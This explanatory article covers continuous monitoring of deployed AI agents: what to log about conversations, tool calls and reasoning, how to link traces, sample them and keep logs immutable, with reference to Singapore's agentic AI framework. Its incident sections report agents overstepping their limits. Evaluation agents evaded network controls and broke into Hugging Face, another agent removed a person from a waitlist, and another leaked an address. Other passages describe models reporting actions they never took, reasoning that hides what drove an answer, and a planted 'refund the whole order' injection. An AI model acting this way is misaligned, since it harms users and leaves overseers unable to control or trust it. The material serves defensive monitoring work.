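# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI agents: what to log, when to alert and how to keep the logs intact

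## What it means to monitor an AI agent after deployment

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to choose and take actions over several steps to reach a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and update business records. Monitoring an agent after deployment means recording what it does while it works for real users, checking that record for signs of trouble and responding to any problems. Engineers have long monitored ordinary software in much the same way, but an agent chooses its sequence of actions as it works, and some of those actions, such as a payment, are hard to undo.

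Governments have begun to give advice on monitoring AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) discusses it at some length in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The agency acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to define an agent, so it lists the usual parts instead: a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols that connect them. Version 1.5 added controls, logging and monitoring to that list, so record-keeping now counts as a core component of an agent.

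### One session, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs 100 parallel instances of a refund agent, which together handle 200,000 sessions a day. The agent has three tools: look_up_order reads the order database, issue_refund pays money back and send_email writes to the customer.

A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The program that runs the agent gives the model a single text containing the shop's standing instructions, a description of the three tools and the customer's message. The model writes some reasoning about what to do, then a tool call, which is a request to an outside function, in this case look_up_order with the order number. The model cannot reach the database itself, so the program carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next step. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing answer without another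 tool call.

One run of the agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end, is a session. An event record is one logged entry that says what happened, when, by whom and with what result. All the event records of a session, in order and under a shared identifier, make up its trace. The trace of the mug session might look like this:

| Time | By whom | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
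| 14:02:07 | Customer | Reports one broken mug and asks for a refund | Session starts |
| 14:02:12 | Model | Writes reasoning: check the order first | Text stored |
| 14:02:13 | Agent | Calls look_up_order | Success: mug $20, coffee machine $160 |
| 14:02:24 | Model | Writes reasoning: the order arrived damaged, so refund it | Text stored |
| 14:02:25 | Agent | Calls issue_refund for $180 | Success: $180 paid |
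| 14:02:38 | Agent | Calls send_email with a confirmation | Success: email sent |

The shop has paid $160 too much. To notice this, it needs a monitor, which is any program or model that reads event records and can raise an alert. An alert is a notice that a record or session needs attention from a person or from another program that can stop the agent.

People cannot do this reading unaided. The shop's 200,000 sessions a day produce 1.2 million records, at six per session. A reviewer who spent one minute on each session would get through 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the shop would need more than 400 reviewers to cover them all. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and says it is hard to extract meaningful information from so many logs, especially when a dangerous anomaly must be found immediately. Requiring human approval for some actions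 can reduce the problem. For example, the shop could require a manager to approve refunds above a certain sum, but smaller refunds would still go through unwatched.

### Actions that succeed and are still wrong

Operators of ordinary software usually monitor uptime (the share of time a service responds), latency (how long it takes to respond) and error codes (the signals a program returns when a request fails). All three would have looked healthy during the mug session, because the service was up, the refund tool responded quickly and every call returned a success. The payment system did what the call specified. The fault was a mismatch between the customer's complaint, the shop's policy and the refund amount, and each of the usual measurements captures at most a small part of that.

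Real agents have made mistakes of this type. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia that was tasked with booking a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to come without the seller's knowledge. Both actions succeeded, so an operator who watched only for failed requests would have had no reason to investigate.

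The older measurements are still worth keeping. IMDA lists getting stuck in loops after errors as a common agent failure, and a burst of error codes is a good sign of it. But the operator cannot use these measurements to determine whether a completed action was the right one.

### Why testing before release is not enough

The shop could try to find such mistakes before any customer uses the agent. IMDA recommends that organisations do this by testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. Because the same input can lead to different behaviour, it also recommends running tests repeatedly and on varied data. But it regards the results as a baseline that monitoring has to complement.

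One reason is that tests can miss rare errors. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 independent test sessions and finds no wrong refunds. If the true rate of wrong refunds is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test therefore cannot rule out rates below about 0.3% at the customary 95% confidence level. At 200,000 sessions a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 600 wrong refunds daily. If 10,000 test sessions had found none, the upper limit would be about 60 a day.

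Even this calculation is optimistic because it assumes that live sessions resemble the test sessions. Customers phrase things in ways no tester thought of, and a few will try to talk the agent into paying. Test environments can only partly imitate these conditions. IMDA wants them to mirror production closely but also warns against giving agents access too early to tools that affect the real world. When several agents work together, their interactions may cause failures that emerge only over time.

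The system also changes after the tests. The shop's engineers might alter look_up_order so that it returns the order total before the item prices, and an agent that passed every test could then start refunding the wrong amount. IMDA therefore suggests a review whenever a model is updated, a tool changes or the business context shifts, with lighter checks for minor changes.

An organisation can limit its exposure while it builds monitoring by keeping the rollout narrow. When GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced its first coding agents in October 2025, it gave them only to its own employees, barred connections to external tool servers and kept the agents to low-risk systems. According to the case study that IMDA published, GovTech began putting central logging and monitoring in place during that first phase, to support wider use in the next. This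 approach is sensible so long as the agent's powers stay narrow until the monitoring exists.

### Three uses of the record

IMDA gives three purposes for monitoring: to intervene in real time, to debug after an incident and to audit at regular intervals. The same records must meet different requirements for each purpose.

Monitoring can stop an agent in time only if it detects the problem quickly. If an agent attempts unauthorised access, for example, the organisation should halt the workflow and escalate to a human supervisor. For the refund agent, a monitor has to read the issue_refund call before the money leaves, or at least while the shop can still recall the payment. An alert the next morning would help only with later sessions.

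Finding the cause of a fault can wait a few hours, but it takes more detail. The payment record shows that $180 went out, but an engineer also needs the look-up result and the model's reasoning to tell whether the database returned a wrong price or the model misread a correct one. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the application did not need. The logged reasoning suggested that the agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. IMDA notes that findings like this make it possible to add more specific safeguards to the agent's instructions.

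A regular audit is slower still. An auditor at the shop might sample a few hundred sessions a month and compare each refund with the complaint behind it. The audit doesn't need to be fast, but it does need complete logs, because if someone has deleted the embarrassing sessions, the sample will make the agent look better than it is.

### What Singapore's framework advises

The monitoring advice is in section 2.3.3 of version 1.5 of the framework, which IMDA published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June. An organisation should first decide what it wants monitoring to achieve and choose what to log on that basis, giving priority to high-risk activities such as database changes or financial transactions. At the shop, issue_refund would have a much higher priority than look_up_order.

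IMDA then recommends monitoring several layers, including the interaction between user and agent, the agent's tool calls and the model's reasoning. The purpose is to locate the source of a failure, as in the $180 case.

It describes three methods for raising alerts. Programmatic rules raise an alert when an agent crosses a defined threshold, for example by attempting unauthorised access or repeating a tool call too often within a given time. Anomaly detection uses statistics or deep learning to detect unusual behaviour that may indicate a malfunction. In the third method, other agents monitor the agent in real time and flag inconsistencies. The mug session suggests why an operator might want more than one of these. A rule against refunds larger than the order total would allow the $180 refund, and a statistical detector might not flag a refund of that size. A second model that reads both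 the complaint and the payment is more likely to detect that one broken mug does not justify refunding a coffee machine.

The response to an alert should depend on its severity. IMDA suggests that low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while more serious ones may require a halt until a person has assessed the case. If an agent malfunctions catastrophically or is compromised, organisations should consider terminating it and switching to a fallback. The process should include some human review throughout, in proportion to the risk.

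IMDA advises making logs immutable. Nobody should be able to delete the traces of problematic behaviour and failures, so that they remain available for analysis and compliance. IMDA also recommends connecting agent monitoring to the tools that engineers already use, including OpenTelemetry (an open standard for recording traces), and feeding what monitoring finds back into tests and training data.

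### Legal standing and open questions

None of this is binding. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the January launch announcement from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), presented the framework as guidance. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers the original version, called compliance voluntary but added that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A shop that ignores section 2.3.3 breaks no rule, but it still has to answer for a wrongful payment or a leaked address under whatever law applies.

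When the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, MDDI (2026) replied on 6 May but did not say what would. On 7 July MDDI (2026) told another MP that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It added that existing laws already address many AI risks. Asked again in August about mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) referred back to its July answer. By 7 October the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

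The advice also leaves much of the engineering open. IMDA does not list the fields an event record should contain, specify how many repeated calls are "too many", or prescribe a storage method that would make logs immutable. Leaving the thresholds open is reasonable, since a coding assistant may repeat a call fifty times in normal operation, while a refund agent should not. The lack of a storage method is a bigger gap, because the method determines whether an administrator with full access could still erase a record. One of the published case studies describes a solution, though IMDA does not require it. A product from the company Terminal 3 records every step an agent takes, including blocked actions, on a ledger that outsiders can verify cryptographically. IMDA has since announced a starter kit for testing agents, which according to The Straits Times also helps organisations analyse logs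 and monitor behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

One incident in which AI agents escaped control is documented publicly in unusual detail. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal evaluations of how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, from 8 July agents circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. Weeks before that, responders had received an alert but had not stopped the evaluation. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded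 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The incident can't be used to estimate how often an agent like the shop's would misbehave, because it didn't happen in a typical customer deployment. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the evaluations ran without the safeguards that surround its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions in place. That figure comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the incident.

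## Recording conversations and tool calls, and linking them

Another company ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, so Hugging Face had to reconstruct the intrusion from what it could see as the target. An agent's operator can record much more: what the user asked, what the agent replied and every request the agent made to a tool. The operator can also store the model's written reasoning, though how far that text can be trusted is a separate question.

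### What to record about a conversation

The conversation layer covers everything that passes between the user and the agent. At the shop, its records would hold these fields:

| Field | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Numbers for the record, the session and the conversation |
| User | Customer account, and how the customer logged in |
| Agent | Name, version and which of the 100 instances was running |
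| Authority | What this customer may ask for, such as refunds on their own orders |
| Instructions | Version of the shop's standing instructions and of the tool descriptions |
| Model | Name of the model requested, and of the model that answered |
| Content | The customer's message, any attachments and the agent's reply |
| Consent | Anything the customer agreed to, such as a voucher instead of money |
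| Time | When the message arrived and when the reply went out |

The version fields can make an investigation much shorter. If wrong refunds begin on a Tuesday and the shop changed the agent's instructions that morning, an engineer can compare sessions under the old and new versions. The log needs two entries for the model because a request may use a general model name while the provider answers with a dated version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a separate field for each.

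Sessions and conversations also need separate numbers. A customer may come back the next day about the same mug, which starts a new session in an old conversation. Without a shared conversation number, a reviewer could miss that the customer has already had a refund.

The conversation log exposes misunderstandings, false promises and attempts to talk the agent into paying. For example, a customer's claim that a manager has already approved the refund may appear only in the customer's message. But the conversation can't show whether the agent did what it told the customer. The reply "I have refunded your $35" looks the same whether or not the agent called issue_refund.

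### What to record about a tool call

A tool call is the point at which a model's text has an effect outside the model. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on agent permissions and took the moment of the call as their unit of analysis, because identity, intent, permission and policy all have to come together there. A record of that moment needs the following:

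| Field | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Trace, record and parent numbers, plus a request key that stays the same if the program repeats a call |
| Parties | The agent that chose the call, the customer it acts for and the credential it used |
| Authority | The permission that applied, and whether a check allowed, blocked or changed the call |
| Tool | Name and version |
| Arguments | The exact values sent, such as order number, amount and currency |
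| Result | The exact response, or the type of error |
| Approval | Whether a rule required one, who gave it, when, and what that person could see |
| Time | Start, end and number of the attempt |

The entries on parties and authority need more care than in ordinary payment software. Surapani and colleagues point out that four parties may be involved: the user who requested the task, the agent that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request.

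Suppose a customer gives a refund agent a neighbour's order number and asks for the money. The agent's credential works for every order in the shop, so the payment service accepts the call. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide powers uses them for someone who lacks them. A record that names only the agent and its credential will look normal. To spot the problem, the shop also needs to record the customer's account and the owner of the order.

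Look-ups are worth recording in full as well as payments, even though IMDA gives priority to high-risk activities, because attacks can arrive through tools that only read. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent reads for information and which may contain an attacker's instructions. The shop's order database has the same weakness if customers can add a delivery note. Someone could write "refund the whole order" there, and the clearest evidence of the attack would be the result of look_up_order.

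Tool records show wrong amounts, repeated calls, blocked attempts and tools that return bad data. They don't show whether an action made sense, as with the $180 refund for the mug, and they miss anything the agent does only in words, such as promising a discount.

### A session that pays twice

In this invented session, the program that runs the agent automatically repeats a call if no reply comes within ten seconds.

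| No. | Time | By whom | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:15:02 | Customer | Reports a cracked teapot and asks for a refund | Session starts |
| 2 | 09:15:06 | Model | Chooses look_up_order | Call requested |
| 3 | 09:15:07 | Agent | Calls look_up_order | Success: teapot $35 |
| 4 | 09:15:10 | Model | Chooses issue_refund | Call requested |
| 5 | 09:15:11 | Agent | Calls issue_refund for $35 | Error: no reply in 10 seconds |
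| 6 | 09:15:22 | Agent | Calls issue_refund for $35 again | Success: $35 paid |
| 7 | 09:15:26 | Agent | Calls send_email with a confirmation of $35 | Success: email sent |
| 8 | 09:15:29 | Agent | Tells the customer that the shop has refunded $35 | Session ends |

The payment service paid $35 on the first attempt, but its reply went missing, so the second attempt paid another $35. None of the eight records shows the first payment, so this looks like a brief network fault that the program fixed by itself. The payment service's own books show both payments, with receipts P-501 and P-502 for the same order. If both attempts had carried the same request key, the service could have recognised the repeat and refused to pay again.

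### Three places to capture a call

The shop can capture a tool call in the program that runs the agent, in a gateway or in the system that receives the call. A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and passes on, checks and records every call.

The program that runs the agent can record the most, including steps that happen entirely inside it, but a single fault can spoil both the agent's work and the record of that work. The model's own account is even less reliable, because a language model can write that it has paid a customer without having made the call. Practitioners writing for CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, list "Did the agent actually do what it said it did?" among the questions that people monitoring agents have to answer.

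A gateway writes its records independently of the agent, and the shop needs to set it up only once for all 100 instances. But it captures only the traffic that goes through it. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway misses planning and retrieval inside the application, local tools, and any calls that bypass it. The article appears on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate these limits.

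The receiving system's receipt is the best evidence of what happened, but it doesn't record the customer's complaint. It may also belong to a bank or courier that shares it slowly or not at all.

Having more than one of these records is useful mainly because they can disagree:

| Agent's report | Gateway record | Payment receipt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $35 | Two calls, one without a reply | Two payments of $35 | A repeated call paid twice |
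| One refund of $35 | No call | No payment | The model reported an action it never took |
| No refund | No call | One payment of $35 | A call bypassed the gateway, or someone else used the credential |
| One refund of $35 | One successful call | No payment | The service accepted the request but has not paid, or failed later |
| One refund of $35 | One call for $35 | One payment of $53 | Something changed the amount after the gateway |

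The shop could match the three sets of records once a day by order number and request key. Receipts without a gateway record deserve attention first, because the money left by a route the shop does not monitor. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as when a payment waits in a queue overnight, so the comparison has to allow for normal delays.

If the three sources agree, that is evidence that the records are true, but not that the refund was right. In the mug session, all three would show $180 whether or not the refund should have been made.

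### Linking the records into a trace

The shop needs links between records from different programs to match a receipt to a complaint. The method of linking them comes from ordinary software, where one click on a website may trigger work in dozens of services.

When the customer's message arrives, the agent program generates a random trace identifier and writes the first record. Each later record gets its own number, a copy of the trace identifier and the number of its parent, the record of the operation that started it. When the agent calls a tool, the program sends the trace identifier and its current record number with the request. The gateway uses that number as the parent of its own record, then passes that record's number to the payment service, which does the same.

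Many systems use a web standard called W3C Trace Context for this. Its main header contains a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character number for the calling record and a flag for whether the caller may be keeping the trace. With short labels in place of the long numbers, the refund part of the teapot session would look like this:

| Record | Parent | Written by | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
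| 1 | None | Agent program | Session |
| 5 | 1 | Agent program | issue_refund, first attempt |
| 5-G | 5 | Gateway | Passes on the call, gets no reply |
| 5-P | 5-G | Payment service | Pays $35, receipt P-501 |
| 6 | 1 | Agent program | issue_refund, second attempt |
| 6-G | 6 | Gateway | Passes on the call, gets a reply |
| 6-P | 6-G | Payment service | Pays $35, receipt P-502 |

An engineer who opens this trace finds two payments under one session. Links matter even more when no single call looks wrong. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agent risks that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, quote OpenAI's view that incidents may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls".

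Parent links show which operation started another, but not what information led the agent to start it. If a delivery note led the agent to refund a whole order, issue_refund would still have the session as its parent, with no link to the look-up that returned the note. Surapani and colleagues use one graph to record who passed authority to whom and a separate one to record where content came from. The shop could approximate the second graph by listing, in each model record, the earlier records whose content was in the model's input. The list would show which records could have influenced the agent, but not which of them did.

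### Handing over to another agent or company

Suppose the shop adds a second agent that examines photos of damaged goods. IMDA describes set-ups like this, in which a supervising agent calls specialist agents as if they were tools. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent record the hand-over. The called agent then records its own model and tool calls under its own name. If the name is missing, Honeycomb's timeline shows the work as "Unknown", and the shop can't tell which agent misjudged the photo.

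Linking records is harder when a task passes to another company. If the shop's agent files a damage claim with a courier's agent, it can include its trace identifier. But the courier may start its own trace, since it has little reason to trust outside identifiers or reveal its internal steps. Both companies should then store both identifiers, so that each can ask the other for the matching records.

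A trace identifier also doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone who has seen it can copy it. One remedy is to sign requests cryptographically. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does this for its outgoing web requests, and the receiving service can check the signature. The courier could keep such a signature with its receipt as evidence of where the claim came from.

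Someone must also keep the combined trail in order. Bengio and colleagues give this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents. That is easy to settle within the shop, but the shop and the courier may not share such a layer. Their contract would then have to specify who records what and how quickly each side hands over its records.

### OpenTelemetry in late 2026

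Records from different products are easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, which IMDA recommends for tracing, has been developing such names, called semantic conventions, for generative AI. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation from start to end. An invoke_agent span covers an agent run, and an execute_tool span covers one tool call. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists further fields for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. These fields include the method, protocol version and resource address.

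The conventions are usable but unfinished. The project moved them into their own repository in June 2026, and Wang found on 21 August that the repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, and each of the next four versions made further changes for generative AI.

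Such changes can cause trouble without any error message. OpenTelemetry says that software already using version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names until the user opts in to the new ones. Two libraries at the shop might therefore write different names for the same thing, and a search for the new name would miss every record from the library still using the old one. Wang advises pinning the version in use and testing the fields the software actually produces, as with any interface that may change.

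Whether content is recorded by default matters more for monitoring. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the text published before the move, advises against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs unless the operator opts in. It gives their size and sensitivity as reasons. Tool call arguments and results are also opt-in. Wang also described content capture as opt-in in August, and added that support for the relevant event still varied between programming languages.

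With this default, the shop would still see the double refund as two issue_refund spans, the first with a time-out error. But the $180 refund for a mug would not stand out, because the span would include the tool's name and the times but not the amount. A team that followed IMDA's advice to adopt OpenTelemetry and kept the default settings could therefore have traces that contain no sums of money.

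An operator that wants to record the content can put it on the span itself, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments, for example. Or it can keep the content in a separate store and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage would let the shop's engineers study timings and errors without access to customers' messages. OpenTelemetry doesn't yet define a common format for the reference, so each team has to create its own.

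For a payment tool, I would treat the amount, currency and order number as required fields whatever the default.

### How the Singapore Consensus list compares

The 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under auditability, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to log inputs, tool invocations, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The shop's fields overlap with this list only in part, and OpenTelemetry's tool span leaves different gaps:

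| Field | Bengio and colleagues, auditability list | OpenTelemetry, execute_tool span |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and user | Not listed here; covered by the principle on traceable identity | No field for the user; agent details sit on the invoke_agent span |
| Authority | Also under traceable identity | No field |
| Versions | Not listed | Agent version and model sit on the invoke_agent span |
| Arguments | Listed as parameters | Opt-in |
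| Results | Listed as outputs and outcomes | Opt-in |
| Approvals | Not listed | No field |
| Times | Not listed | Start and end of every span |

The list probably omits times because they are too obvious to mention. Versions and approvals are easier to forget, and a team that used the list as a complete specification could leave them out. If the agent then issued a wrong refund, the team would struggle to find out which instructions the agent had and whether a person had approved the payment.

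The list names outcomes separately from outputs, and many logs don't contain outcomes. If an output is what the tool returned and an outcome is what happened as a result, the teapot session has an output of "$35 paid" and an outcome of $70 paid. The agent program can't record that outcome by itself, so the shop would need the payment receipts.

The report also recommends letting users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. It cites an OpenAI proposal for a ledger of actions, which a user could check without approving each step. For the shop, this could be a page listing both payments, and an honest customer might report the second before any engineer noticed it.

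### How links break

**Lost identifiers.** The simplest failure occurs when a program receives a trace identifier and does not pass it on. A message queue may drop it, or an older tool may ignore the header. The MCP conventions describe how to pass trace context across the connection, but Wang warns that not every implementation does so. When the identifier is lost, the payment service's record appears as a separate trace with no parent. The shop can measure this problem by counting records whose parent is missing and by running a daily test session that should produce a known number of records.

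**Clock differences.** Two computers rarely agree exactly on the time. Suppose the gateway sends the second refund request at 09:15:22.0 and gets the reply at 09:15:23.0. By the payment service's clock, the request arrived at 09:15:19.2 and the reply left at 09:15:19.8. If the shop sorted the records by time, the payment would seem to come before the request.

The error can be estimated from the four times t1 (request sent), t2 (request received), t3 (reply sent) and t4 (reply received). The difference between the clocks is about ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2, which here is (−2.8 − 3.2) / 2, or −3.0 seconds, so the payment service's clock is about three seconds slow. This method assumes that the request and the reply took equally long to travel. Their total travel time was 0.4 seconds, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.2 seconds. Parent links give the right order even without this correction,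 which is a good reason not to rely on times alone.

**Unlogged sub-agents.** An agent may start sub-agents that write no records. Bengio and colleagues note that some systems create, copy and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that lasting credentials become impractical. Operators can look for unlogged sub-agents by comparing the model provider's bill with the usage in the logs. If the bill lists 30% more tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than the logs do, some model calls are probably going unrecorded.

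Practitioners writing for CNCF advise against making a tool wait while the program sends its trace. They collect spans in memory and send them in batches, accepting that some will be lost if the trace store is unreachable. That is sensible for debugging data, but a crash could erase the only record of a payment. They also recommend a separate append-only log of every tool call. For the issue_refund tool, the gateway could hold the payment until its entry in that log is safely stored. Customers would sometimes wait longer for their money, which seems acceptable.

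### How much data this produces

The mug session had six records. Adding the closing reply and the payment receipt makes eight, and 4 KB per record is a reasonable assumption for short messages. With these illustrative figures, the shop's daily volume is:

200,000 sessions × 8 records × 4 KB = 6.4 GB

Six months of this comes to about 1.2 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, so a shop of this size has little reason to delete records just to save disk space. However, search tools and monitoring services can cost much more than the disk, and every stored message is a privacy risk.

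The total can grow quickly if the shop records the model's full input at every step. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds all the text the model reads, so each new record repeats the earlier messages. If each of n steps adds 4 KB, the stored total is 4 × n(n + 1) / 2 KB. That is 144 KB instead of 32 KB for 8 steps, and about 20 MB instead of 400 KB for a coding agent that takes 100 steps. Storing only the new text at each step, with a reference to what came before, avoids most of the growth.

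### Sampling without losing the important sessions

Sampling means keeping some traces and discarding the rest. The easiest method is to choose at random, when each session begins, whether to keep its trace. If the shop keeps 10% of sessions and 20 sessions in a day contain a certain fault, it will keep two of the 20 on average. It will keep none of them on about one such day in eight (0.9^20 is roughly 12%).

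It is even worse if each program samples sessions independently. If the agent program, the gateway and the payment service each keep a random 10%, only one session in a thousand is recorded in all three. The programs need to use the same sampling decision, either by passing it along with the trace identifier or by calculating it from the identifier with the same rule.

A shared sampling decision at the start still comes too early. OpenTelemetry's conventions list only one attribute, the type of operation, that should be available for sampling when a tool span is created. At that point nobody knows whether the call will fail, whether the program will repeat it or how many payments will result. The shop should therefore wait to decide until the session has ended and the receipts have arrived.

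Waiting takes little memory at this scale. The shop averages about 2.3 sessions per second, so ten minutes of sessions is roughly 1,400 traces. At 32 KB each, they take up about 45 MB, and even ten times that at busy hours would be manageable. Records held in memory do need protection against a crash.

After the wait, the shop could apply rules like these:

- Keep the whole trace if the agent attempted a refund, even if the gateway blocked it.
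- Keep the whole trace if it contains an error, a repeated call, an approval, an alert or a mismatch with a receipt.
- Keep every trace for the first few days after a change to the model, instructions or tools.
- Keep a random 10% of everything else, plus a short summary of each discarded session.

The random portion is meant to catch faults that nobody has thought of yet. Each of its sessions represents ten ordinary sessions, so if reviewers find a fault in 12 of them, the best estimate is that about 120 ordinary sessions have it. The shop has to store the sampling rate with each trace, or later readers won't know how to scale the count.

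These rules would save less storage than the 10% figure suggests. If 40% of sessions involve a refund and the other conditions are rare, the shop keeps 80,000 refund sessions and 12,000 others in full, plus 108,000 summaries of perhaps 1 KB each. That is about 3.1 GB a day, nearly half the original volume. The rules would save far more for an agent that mostly answers questions, because few of its sessions would need to be kept in full.

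If content is stored separately, messages may remain after the span that pointed to them has been dropped. This can happen because OpenTelemetry recommends that software supporting a special function for uploading content run it whether or not the span survives sampling. To prevent this, the shop should store the trace identifier with the messages and apply the same sampling decision to the messages and the span.

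## Recording the model's reasoning

The conversation and tool records show that the refund agent paid $180 for a broken $20 mug, but not why. Between looking up the order and paying, the model wrote a short text about what to do. Engineers call such text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it is the third layer that IMDA recommends monitoring. The shop has to decide how far to believe the trace, because it has nothing to check it against, whereas it can check a refund record against a payment receipt.

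### What an operator can store

Several kinds of text belong to this layer:

| Item | What it is | Illustration from the mug session |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Everything the model wrote before its reply or tool call | Several paragraphs on the damage, the policy and the amount |
| Provider's summary | A shortened version of the trace, which the provider generates | "Decided to refund a damaged order" |
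| Stated plan | A plan in the agent's ordinary output, written because its instructions ask for one | "Check the order, then refund the mug" |
| Rejected options | Alternatives the model considered and dropped | "Could ask for a photo, but the customer sounds upset" |
| Retrieved passages | Documents that the program fetched and added to the model's input | The refund policy, version 12 |

Retrieved passages are the most dependable records in the table, because the program that fetched them can log the exact text. The model writes all the others except the summary, which is an even less direct record. Rejected options are the easiest to lose, because a two-sentence summary has little room for them.

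The shop's choice of model largely determines how much of the reasoning it can record. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the shop can run the model itself and keep the whole trace. Among the large closed providers, OpenAI gives developers only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, and Anthropic and Google both moved to summaries in 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), even Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's raw reasoning for only two days of a three-day test. It had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had no such access to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Providers also change access between models, so the shop should check the documentation for the exact version it uses.

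Each reasoning record should include the kind of text it holds, the model that wrote it and the reasoning effort the shop requested. If the text is missing, the record should show whether the model wrote none, the provider withheld it or the shop's program failed to save it. If the field were just left blank, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the model had stopped writing out its reasoning or the logger had broken.

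### One payment with three possible causes

Suppose the customer with the broken mug also forwards an email from the courier, and the agent refunds $180 as before. The tool call would look the same in each of these invented cases:

| Cause | What the trace might contain | What the shop should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Misread policy | "Damaged orders get a full refund" (the policy says damaged items) | Reword the policy and recheck refunds made under that version |
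| Planted instruction | "The courier's email says to return the full order value" | Search other sessions for the same email and limit what outside text can trigger |
| Deliberate shortcut | "I should ask which item broke, but a full refund closes the case sooner" | Suspend automatic refunds and review the agent's instructions and model |

Without the trace, a reviewer would find the email in the conversation log and probably blame it in all three cases. The shop might then spend a week filtering emails while a badly worded policy kept causing wrong refunds.

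The trace is also written before the agent acts. In the mug session, the model wrote its reasoning one second before the payment, which is enough time for a program to hold the call. The trace can also explain behaviour that would otherwise be baffling. When one of OpenAI's agents left a message on an internal server in May 2026, OpenAI could find the explanation in the agent's reasoning, which was that another agent might have a file it needed.

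An engineer can test an explanation in the reasoning trace by rerunning the session with and without the input it mentions. If the agent refunds the whole order in 12 of 20 runs with the courier's email and in 11 of 20 without it, the email probably made little difference, even if it appears in the trace as the reason for the refund.

### Does the text reflect what drove the action?

Researchers use a larger version of this comparison to measure faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

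Both models are now well out of date, but later work with open-weight models has found the same kind of gap and also compared the reasoning with the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged a misleading hint in its reasoning. For two models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it would miss more than 90%, although cut-off outputs explain a little of the figure for Step-3.5-Flash. The model acknowledged the hint in the answer alone in only 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, it acknowledged the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

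The paper suggests flagging any divergence between the reasoning and the answer. In a shop, this would raise too many false alarms, because a polite refund agent will often consider whether a customer is lying and leave this out of its reply, as a human clerk would. A narrower check would work better, such as flagging sessions where the agent's reasoning refers to an instruction from an email or delivery note but its reply doesn't.

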